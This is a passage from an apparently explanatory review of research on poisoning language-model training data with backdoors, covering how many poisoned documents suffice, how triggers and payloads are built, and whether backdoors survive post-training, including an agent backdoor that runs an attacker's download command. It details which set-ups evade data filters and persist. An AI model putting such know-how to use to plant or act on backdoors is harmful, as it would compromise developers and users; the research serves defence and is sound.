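Clean text can't dilute a made-up trigger string, because none of it contains the string. If the trigger is a surname, a larger corpus contains more ordinary uses of it, so an attacker would have to add proportionally more poisoned documents. A constant number of documents is therefore plausible only for a trigger that hardly anyone else uses. Similarly, 101 attack emails barely changed the SpamBayes filter's score for "thanks" but ruined its scores for rarer words.

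This counting argument implies that one document would be enough, since it would give the made-up string a share of 100%, but one document doesn't plant a backdoor. Training changes a neural network's weights in small steps. Each step raises the score of the token that comes next in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. The increase is close to its maximum while the model gives the payload a low probability, and it shrinks as the model learns. Planting a backdoor takes several of these steps, and unrelated text can partly undo them because it changes the same weights. Only experiments can show how many documents this takes.

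### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per weight, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

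Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to make the model answer with nonsense when someone typed the trigger. The researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random through the training data.

The researchers chose a backdoor that produces nonsense partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous questions is detectable only after post-training has taught the model to refuse, since a model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text with or without the trigger.

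To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, which for a text of T tokens is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) )

A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text looked noticeably broken.

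With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training for every model size and amount of data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The poison rate is that total divided by the number of tokens in each training set.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share held by 250 poisoned documents |
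|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half data | 6 billion | 0.0070% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 600 million, double data | 24 billion | 0.0018% |
| 2 billion, half data | 20 billion | 0.0021% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 2 billion, double data | 80 billion | 0.0005% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues quote a poison rate of 0.0035% for the smallest model, based on the standard 12 billion tokens. Their range of 6 to 260 billion tokens starts below 12 billion because it includes the run with half the data. The poison rate falls by a factor of more than 40 from the top of the table to the bottom, but the result is the same. If the rate determined how well a model learns the trigger, the attack should have become much weaker.

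### How constant the number is

The study tried only three counts, so its results only narrow the threshold to between 100 and 250 documents. If the smallest model needed 110 and the largest needed 240, the results at the end of training would look the same as if every model needed the same number.

The learning curves provide some evidence, because they show how many poisoned documents each model had read when it began producing nonsense. With 500 documents, the curves for different model sizes overlapped throughout training. That overlap would be unlikely if the largest model needed twice as many documents as the smallest.

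A more serious problem is that model size and data grew together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, while additional clean text may weaken what they learn. These effects could roughly cancel out, in which case the number of poisoned documents needed would appear constant only when size and data grow at the standard ratio. The runs with half and double the data test this, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and models of up to 2 billion weights.

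Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that clean text dilutes some kinds of learning. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into training data up to 256 times each, then trained models with 1 or 8 billion weights on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. At the same number of repetitions, the 8-billion-weight model memorized the inserted text less well when trained on the larger corpus. But the larger model also memorized text after fewer repetitions than the smaller one, which could offset the dilution when model and corpus grow together.

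Wei and colleagues measured memorisation, though, not backdoors. A biography shares most of its words and sentence patterns with millions of other texts, whereas a made-up trigger shares nothing with them, so by the counting argument, the trigger should be diluted less. Souly and colleagues' measure could also miss some dilution, since an increase in perplexity can shrink a long way from 200 before it reaches 50.

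The difference matters because developers now train many models on far more tokens per weight than the standard ratio. Wei and colleagues cite 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, Meta's family of openly released models. For the version with 8 billion weights, that is 1,875 tokens per weight, more than 90 times the ratio in most of Souly and colleagues' runs. Such a model would probably need more than 250 poisoned documents, but nobody seems to have tested this.

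### Repetition, consistency, distinctness and position

Souly and colleagues also ran tests that took less compute and used a different payload, in which the model switches from English to German. They took Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training and continued training it with poisoned text added. In each poisoned passage, the 300 tokens after the trigger were in German. The attack success rate was the share of triggered responses that switched language.

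The researchers varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had trained on. It also depended on how they distributed those passages across batches, the groups of text a model processes between updates to its weights. When the poison was concentrated in fewer, denser batches, the model needed more poisoned passages to learn the trigger. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning takes a certain number of successive updates, so a second poisoned passage in the same batch adds less than one in the next batch.

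An extreme version of the test used batches that contained only poisoned passages. The backdoor worked reliably after about four of them, whether the model had previously seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches, which supports the main result. But each batch held 1,024 passages, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned passages, far more than 250. Even if the number needed is constant for one payload and training method, it may be different for another. Text that strangers plant on the web would probably end up thinly scattered, which is more efficient for the attacker.

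Fine-tuning took fewer examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless they contained a trigger, and varied the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They fitted this equation to the attack success rate, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the total:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

By this fit, reaching 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same points, so the formula summarizes this range but is a poor guide beyond it. The attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with the German payload passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

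The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. Developers choose the learning rate, and outsiders usually can't find out what it is.

None of these tests measured how consistent the poison has to be, because the payload followed the trigger in every poisoned example. The counting argument suggests that inconsistency would weaken the trigger. If a made-up string appeared in 250 poisoned documents, and journalists and security researchers then wrote 750 pages quoting it in normal sentences, nonsense would follow it only a quarter of the time. Publicity could therefore make a trigger less effective in models trained on the next corpus, but it wouldn't affect a model already trained on the poison.

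How distinct a trigger is depends on the whole context, not only on the word itself. The fine-tuning experiment described below used an everyday word as a trigger, and it worked because the word came at the end of a harmful question, where it otherwise almost never appeared.

A poison with no trigger at all behaves very differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

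Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a simple smooth theory, a would be 2. The poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss on clean text is flat at its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl, the damage grows with the square of the shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the signal in real data. In either case, general damage depends on the share of poison, so 250 documents do less of it as the corpus grows. The near-constant count applies to backdoors and shouldn't be carried over to attempts to make a model worse at everything.

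The timing of the poison matters because later training on clean text can gradually weaken a backdoor. After planting the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued training on at least 1,700 clean batches, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even among models in which the backdoor had worked almost perfectly. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. In a separate run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more clean text than the one before.

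The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor. After a little training on clean text, they almost never did, while the real trigger still worked much of the time. A tester would then be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

In fine-tuning, the attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly. The effect of poison placed only at the start mostly wore off. Poison placed at the end worked with about 100 examples or more if the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed when the learning rate shrank toward zero, as it does in many training runs. Wei and colleagues found that ordinary text fades in pretraining too. A 1-billion-weight model retained nothing of passages inserted only in the first quarter of its training, and it retained passages from the last quarter better than evenly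 spread ones. An attacker who plants text on the web can't control when the model trains on it or how the learning rate changes.

### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. Researchers had generally expected it to weaken the backdoor or have no effect.

Researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Each request for a list mentioned the same first name, the trigger. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote it. A second copy fine-tuned on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written in response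 to requests with other names or no name, 72% of responses to prompts with the trigger name were in German. With other names, the rate stayed at zero.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same 5,000 lists had no effect when the researchers repeated them for as many steps as the full mixture. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones gave a rate of at most 4%. When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 59% with 30% of the data poisoned and was zero with all of it poisoned.

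Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum to data while keeping the weights small. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger always occur together, so the fit can't separate their effects on the German. Suppose, for illustration, that the task is a signal of strength 3 and the trigger a signal of strength 1. Ridge regression then divides the effect between them in proportion to the squares of their strengths, 9 to 1, so the trigger gets only a tenth. The trigger therefore has little effect when it later appears in an unrelated question. Including clean examples, which contain the task without any German, rules out the task as the cause and shifts nearly all of the effect to the trigger.

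The same pattern appeared when the poison was visible. The researchers used 600 examples that answered a request for a bird species with an obsolete name from the 1830s. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B sounded like a person from the 19th century in about 8% of responses to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the rate to 72%. The pattern also held for a small image classifier. Trained on 500 digits marked with a white patch and mislabelled as sevens, it classified 10% of other patched digits as sevens. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the rate rose to 61%.

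Clean data didn't substitute for repeated poisoned examples or for the trigger. The rate in another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, was below 8% with 100 poisoned bird names instead of 600 and the same total number of examples. Removing the trigger from the poisoned number lists eliminated the effect.

These experiments fine-tuned models on small datasets, and they are probably weak evidence about whether 250 documents is the right number for pretraining. A pretraining corpus already contains ordinary text of almost every kind, which provides the contrast. The finding matters more for testing suspicious data. A developer who trains a model on a suspicious batch alone may see nothing wrong, but the same batch could still plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the training data.

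### When the training data contains no trigger or no payload

The simplest way to look for a backdoor in a corpus is to search for odd strings that keep appearing before the same kind of text. But Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a response to a trigger even when neither the trigger nor the response appears in the corpus. They wanted to help dataset publishers find out whether somebody has trained on their data.

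They began with a secret pair, a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten tokens. For any text, one can calculate the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would move a model's weights. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for other texts whose gradient points the same way as the secret pair's, by maximising

cos( ∇_θ L(secret pair), ∇_θ L(poison) )

where L is the loss and a cosine of 1 means that the directions match exactly. Training on the poison then moves the weights roughly as if the model had read the secret pair.

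The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. They entered the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. A given token would be in the top 20 by chance 0.04% of the time. For the largest model, the probability of this many matches occurring by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

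So the model had certainly learned something about the secret, but this test is easier to pass than a normal test of attack success, because a token can be among the top 20 without ever appearing in an answer. In one experiment, poison made up 0.003% of 5 billion tokens, or about 290 passages, counting repeats. That is close to 250, but the researchers didn't test whether this kind of learning depends on the number of poisoned passages or their share of the tokens.

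An outsider would find this method hard to use. Bouaziz and colleagues had to know how the target model splits text into tokens and train a similar model before they could write the poison. The poison was also incoherent, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. A developer who filtered the training data with such a classifier would have removed all the poison, although a search for the trigger would have found nothing.

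In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models and GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, none of which contained a harmful answer. In the poisoned examples, a harmful question ended with one extra word, the trigger, and the whole answer was "Sure". An equal number of other harmful questions, without the trigger, got a refusal.

Models trained on more than roughly 50 poisoned examples answered "Sure" almost every time they saw the trigger. The Llama models often went on to give the harmful answer, in up to about 80% of responses, while GPT-3.5-turbo mostly stopped after "Sure". On average, the trigger made a harmful answer about five times as likely. The threshold barely changed with dataset size, or between models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

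The Llama models could already write the harmful text, and the poison only taught them when to stop refusing, which may be why so few examples were enough. A filter that looks for harmful answers would miss these examples, but a person reading the data would surely be suspicious of fifty dangerous questions all answered "Sure". The attacker in Tan and colleagues' paper is a contractor or data supplier who writes both the questions and the answers. A stranger who posts on the web has much less control over the data that developers use at this stage.

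In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model only on good behaviour. They fine-tuned it to act like the robot in the *Terminator* sequels, which is a protector. The model turned malicious when told that the year was that of the first film, in which the robot is a killer. To make that connection, it relied on what it already knew about the films. The researchers didn't test realistic poisoning settings or defences, so the result is mainly a warning that an inspector can approve every training example and still miss the behaviour the examples produce together.

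### Three objections

The most common objection is that nonsense is the easiest payload for a model to learn. Any random token will do, so every poisoned document teaches the same behaviour. To put a security hole into code, a model has to write something different in each program, and learning that presumably takes more examples, and more varied ones. Anthropic limits its own account of the study to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. When people shared the result as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed, the Birchtree blog post *LLMs can be poisoned* quoted another of Anthropic's caveats, that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety rules.

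Souly and colleagues partly address this with their fine-tuning tests, in which a few dozen examples were enough to make a model answer harmful questions. But those models had already finished pretraining, and they learned from tidy question-and-answer pairs. It is still unknown how many documents it takes to plant a harmful payload during pretraining, though Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tried attacks on agents at lower poison rates.

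It is also unclear how far the result extends to the largest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that 13 billion weights is much smaller than today's leading models, many of which are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. A model with a trillion weights is 77 times the size of the largest one in the study, while the study's own models span a factor of 22. However, the number of poisoned documents needed showed no sign of rising within that span, and larger models generally need fewer examples. I would be surprised if the number started to grow in proportion to the corpus, but that is a guess, because nobody seems to have published a direct replication on models that large by late 2026.

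The strongest objection is that Souly and colleagues put the poison straight into the training data. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that a real attacker would first have to get it there. Souly and colleagues reply that as a corpus grows, attackers have more places to plant text, while the number of documents they need stays about the same. That is a fair point, but the 250 documents must all reach the training data, and given the probability that a comment is included, an attacker would need far more than 250 attempts.

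Planted comments are also far shorter than the documents in the experiment, so each one may have less effect on the model. Short comments might be enough if the model mostly needs 250 examples of the trigger and the start of the payload, but not if it needs long stretches of nonsense. The experiment didn't vary document length or test the more natural wording that an attacker might need to get past a rewriting model like the one Graf and colleagues used.

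## Whether a planted backdoor survives later training

People usually use models that have gone through post-training after pretraining. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but in their main experiments they did not test whether it would survive post-training.

Post-training usually combines three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the words of carefully chosen answers. Preference training raises the probability of the better answer in a pair relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

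### Why clean training might not erase a backdoor

Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so later training on it may not remove a backdoor. Every training step changes the weights that store the backdoor, but no example pairs a triggered prompt with a correct answer. Any change to the backdoor is therefore a side effect of training on something else.

For a small step on one clean example, with learning rate η, the side effect is roughly

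Δ log p_θ(payload | trigger) ≈ η · ⟨∇_θ log p_θ(payload | trigger), ∇_θ log p_θ(clean answer | clean prompt)⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying two gradients entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is negative if learning the clean answer pushes the weights away from the payload, and near zero if the two behaviours are mostly unrelated. Training on cooking questions probably has little effect on a backdoor that makes the model write nonsense after a made-up string. Safety training should do more damage to a backdoor that makes the model answer dangerous questions, because it teaches the model to refuse similar ones.

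Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only discourage actions that the model tries. If no practice task contains the trigger, the model almost never attempts the payload, so the scoring program has almost nothing to penalise.

### Four payloads, one of which failed

Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on models poisoned during pretraining, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training on helpful and safe answers. The poisoned documents were made-up chats in the formats of several existing chatbots. The researchers left out the format used in post-training because an outside attacker wouldn't know it.

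| Payload | Trigger needed? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Yes | Nonsense in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | In models above 1 billion weights, leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or a false claim, over another | No | A consistent shift toward the planted preference |

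The nonsense backdoor also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, and at 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues didn't lower the rate for the other payloads.

The failure on harmful requests offers limited reassurance. The trigger still changed the model's behaviour, but it often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data, may not have been capable enough to write one. Alternatively, post-training may have targeted this payload directly. The harmful questions in the poison and the safe answers in post-training came from the same public collection, so the model may have learned to refuse much the same questions that the poison had taught it to answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

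Souly and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on examples that contradicted the payload. In copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with a backdoor that switched answers to German, about 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30%. The same method brought it close to zero in a Pythia model that had learned the backdoor in continued pretraining. Developers can do this for harmful answers because they already train against those, but it is harder to do for a payload they haven't thought of.

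Training on unrelated clean data sometimes removes a backdoor too. In Souly and colleagues' tests with poison only at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 harmless examples removed the backdoor almost completely, however many poisoned examples came before them. So either the gradients of unrelated behaviours are sometimes related, or small effects add up over enough steps. But that backdoor was learned in fine-tuning, and one learned over a whole pretraining run might be stored differently in the weights.

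### An agent that runs an attacker's command

The payloads described so far are text for someone to read, but Hu and colleagues planted one that acts on the user's computer. Their poisoned agent writes a command that downloads and runs a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the same payload could later do something different.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that answers requests with shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. Supervised fine-tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks, and another 15,000 safety examples. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line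 tasks.

The study compares two triggers. One is a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, for example in a message attached to an unrelated request. The other is any file path that contains a certain company's name. Employees of that company would type such paths in their normal work, so the attacker wouldn't have to do anything after planting the poison.

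The researchers let the agent try each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times. The table gives the results after all three stages of post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Model size | Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary path | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
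| 1.7 billion | Ordinary path | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | Ordinary path | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

The 92.7% figure means that nearly every prompt produced the command at least once in 32 tries. On any one try, the largest model produced it about half the time.

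Hu and colleagues justify counting 32 tries by pointing out that a deployed agent meets a trigger over many conversations and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable, but in the test all 32 tries use the same prompt. With the rare string, the 4-billion model succeeded in 1.8% of single tries. If each try had the same independent chance, at least one of 32 would succeed for

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

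of prompts. The measured share was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts, where about one try in six worked, while the rest never worked at all. An agent that met the trigger in 32 different requests would get a fresh draw each time, and the chance of at least one success might then be nearer to 44% than to 10.5%. A single triggered message that the agent reads once has about a 2% chance.

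Results also vary widely between runs. For the ordinary path at 1.7 billion weights, three runs of the same recipe gave results ranging from 24% to 84%. An attacker who did everything right could still get a weak backdoor because of the order in which the model happened to read its data.

### What each training stage did

In the 4-billion model, the 32-try success rate for the ordinary path was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For the rare string, the rates at the same stages were 0.4%, 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

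The tests used the chat format of the finished agent, which a pretrained model hasn't learned, so the low scores after pretraining mostly show that the model couldn't yet respond to this kind of test. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor became visible. The higher scores after clean fine-tuning are therefore not evidence that it strengthened the backdoor. The study shows that a backdoor remained at the end, but not how much of it fine-tuning removed.

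The later stages are easier to interpret because the format stayed the same. Preference training made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning lowered some of the rates a little, for example from 6.9% to 4.0% for the rare string in the model with 1.7 billion weights. The agents made roughly 32,000 attempts in this stage (200 tasks with 16 attempts each, repeated ten times), but they were very unlikely to write the command without a trigger, so the scoring would have had little to correct.

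### Clean prompts, clean models and a missing comparison

As a control, Hu and colleagues gave the poisoned agents 300 ordinary command-line requests, and none of the agents wrote the malicious command at any stage of post-training. In a second control, they repeated the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, and the command appeared in at most 0.06% of single tries. Agents trained without poison never produced it, with or without the trigger.

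Poisoned and clean agents did about equally well on normal work. After reinforcement learning, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models matched the reference command exactly in 11.5% of tests, and the clean one in 11.9%. Both scores are low, and these agents write only one command at a time, so they are much weaker than the coding agents people now leave to work for hours.

For the ordinary path, the researchers don't report how the poisoned agents answered the same requests with a different company's name in the path. The clean agents can't replace this comparison, because they had never read the attacker's address and could hardly have written it by chance. The command clearly came from the poison, but it is less clear whether the company's name was needed to trigger it or whether another setup request with a file path would have done so too.

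The researchers checked whether the agents had merely memorised paths. The main test used paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 92.0% on these paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of paths.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably overstates the advantage of an ordinary trigger, because the two tests used different kinds of request. The ordinary paths appeared in requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is a plausible answer. The rare string appeared next to unrelated chores such as checking files or logs, and the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything. Some of the gap may therefore come from how well the payload fits the request. Testing both triggers in both kinds of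 request would show how much.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

All the results above come from documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrate the link with invented conversations, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the command.

In the model with 4 billion weights, the demonstrations reached only 3.2% in 32 tries with the ordinary path and 0.0% with the rare string. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while statements teach something closer to a belief, which that training never corrects. Earlier work found that a model can act on a claim after training on documents that merely assert it.

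This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The two sets of documents also differed in format and variety, with 50 writing styles for the statements and 20 for the demonstrations. The demonstrations also scored close to zero before fine-tuning, although the test format hid most backdoors at that stage. They may have failed because the model never learned a usable link, leaving nothing for fine-tuning to overwrite.

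Demonstrations do not always fail either. Zhang and colleagues also used invented conversations, and their backdoor, which made the model produce nonsense, survived fine-tuning and preference training almost intact. A model can produce nonsense in any format, but writing one exact command in response to a new kind of request is harder.

The weakness of demonstrations is little comfort to a developer, because statements in technical prose look like the rest of the web and lack the unusual format that a filter could look for in planted conversations.

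### Smaller doses

At about 200 tokens per document, a poison rate of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents, far more than most outsiders could plant. Hu and colleagues therefore trained the 4-billion-parameter model on smaller doses of poison, using the rare string. They could do only one run at each dose.

| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per single try |
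|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 1.4% at the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, is 14 prompts out of 1,000, or about 22 successes in 32,000 tries. The same tasks without the trigger produced no successes, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived. But twenty times as many documents gave a lower rate, which the researchers attribute to chance, and one run isn't enough to tell how often 2,500 documents would leave such a trace.

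In five more single runs, across all three model sizes, the researchers planted 250 documents, which had been enough to make models produce nonsense when planted in pretraining. None of the agents ever produced the command. No run tried 250 documents with the rare string in the largest model, which has 4 billion weights, but the figure of 250 still doesn't carry over directly to this payload.

The ordinary path also lost its advantage when there were few poisoned documents. With 2,500, it scored zero at both model sizes tested, 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Clean text may have diluted the poisoning, because a company's name, unlike a made-up string, also appears in plenty of clean documents.

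### A planted preference that mostly fades

Graf and colleagues got nearly the opposite result about size. In their experiment with text favouring one company over another, they used three pairs of companies and trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on about 40 tokens per weight. Post-training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

Their name-swapping test measured which company the model preferred, using 20 new questions for each pair. A clean model chose the planted company a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that share.

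| Model size | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison shifted models of every size by about 19 or 20 points. Afterward, the smallest model kept 40% of that shift and the largest only 14%. In the largest model, doses that differed a hundredfold left almost the same shift (2.6 and 2.3 points). With only 60 test questions, differences this small may well be chance, and the last row can fairly be read as showing little or no remaining effect.

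How much of the effect survived fine-tuning also depended on the planted text's format. Text with and without labels marking the question and answer shifted the base models equally. After fine-tuning, a 2.2-point shift remained in the 1.3-billion-parameter model when the text had labels, but without any labels the model was 0.3 points below the clean one. A planted web comment could take either form.

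### Why size might help in one study and hurt in the other

In larger models, the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents was stronger, but the preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded more. The experiments differ in too many ways for either result to refute the other.

| | Agent backdoor | Planted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | One fixed command, after a trigger | Favouring a company, with no trigger |
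| Measure | Whether the agent writes the command | Which of two given sentences is more probable |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights |
| Pretraining text | 100 billion tokens for every size | About 40 tokens per weight |
| Planted text | Hundreds of thousands of different documents | 40 question-and-answer pairs, repeated |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |

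The type of payload is the most obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Clean chat examples don't involve the trigger, but they may well include comparisons and recommendations, and a larger model might learn a neutral manner from them more thoroughly. Yet a planted preference can survive in a large model. Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences, used the same kind of probability test, and found a consistent shift after both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion weights. They apparently divided their 0.1% of poison among a hundred comparisons, so each got a far smaller share than in the experiment by Graf and colleagues.

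Graf and colleagues tested the pretrained models in the same format as the poison but the fine-tuned ones in a chat format. Some of the drop after fine-tuning could come from this change, if the preference is tied to the original format and larger models learn that tie more precisely. Hu and colleagues used the chat format from the start, which hid the backdoor before fine-tuning and made it seem to grow. Testing Graf and colleagues' fine-tuned models in the poison's format would be a simple check, but neither paper reports one.

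Larger models ended with a stronger agent backdoor, and Hu and colleagues suspect that they are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But the larger models may instead have learned the backdoor better in pretraining and then lost the same share of it as the small ones, or they may have been better at turning a written rule into a working command. Without a usable measurement of the backdoor before fine-tuning, we can't distinguish between these explanations.

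Neither experiment separated the effect of model size from that of the amount of training. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The small models might have done worse because they were trained far past the usual ratio. In a few extra runs, the researchers kept the ratio near 25 and planted 50,000 documents with the rare string in each model's training data. The 32-try success rates were 0.6% at 0.6 billion weights, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These are single runs, and the poison rate fell as the corpus grew, so they don't show an opposite trend. But they do show that the steady rise was specific to a set-up with a fixed corpus and a fixed dose.

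In the preference experiment, larger models trained on more clean text and more poison. If a planted pair has about 50 tokens, then at the 0.1% rate the smallest model trained on each of the 40 pairs about 1,300 times, and the largest about 26,000 times. That much repetition might produce something closer to a memorised phrase than a general preference, and fine-tuning might displace it more easily. The agent poison covered 10,000 topics in 50 styles. This explanation also fits the preferences that survived in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used 4,000 different questions. Nobody has tested it by varying the number of distinct documents while keeping the total amount of poison the same.

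The amount of post-training is unlikely to explain why the agents kept their backdoor while the other models lost most of their preference, since the agents went through three stages and the other models only one. The content of the post-training might explain it, because command-line tasks have little to do with the planted rule. The learning rate might too, as the stated rate was twice as high in the preference experiment. Finding out would require putting both kinds of poisoned model through both kinds of post-training.

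Other evidence leans toward larger models being more vulnerable, but most of it concerns poison added after pretraining. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and found that they lasted through standard post-training, especially in larger models. Bowen and colleagues (2024) found larger models easier to poison by fine-tuning, but this result concerns learning the behaviour, not keeping it. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for the backdoor that repeats the prompt. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of false beliefs planted in continued pretraining, reports greater resistance in larger models once a corrupted preference has consolidated. If this means resistance to being corrected, defenders would find larger models harder to repair, but that study also concerns a different stage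 of training.

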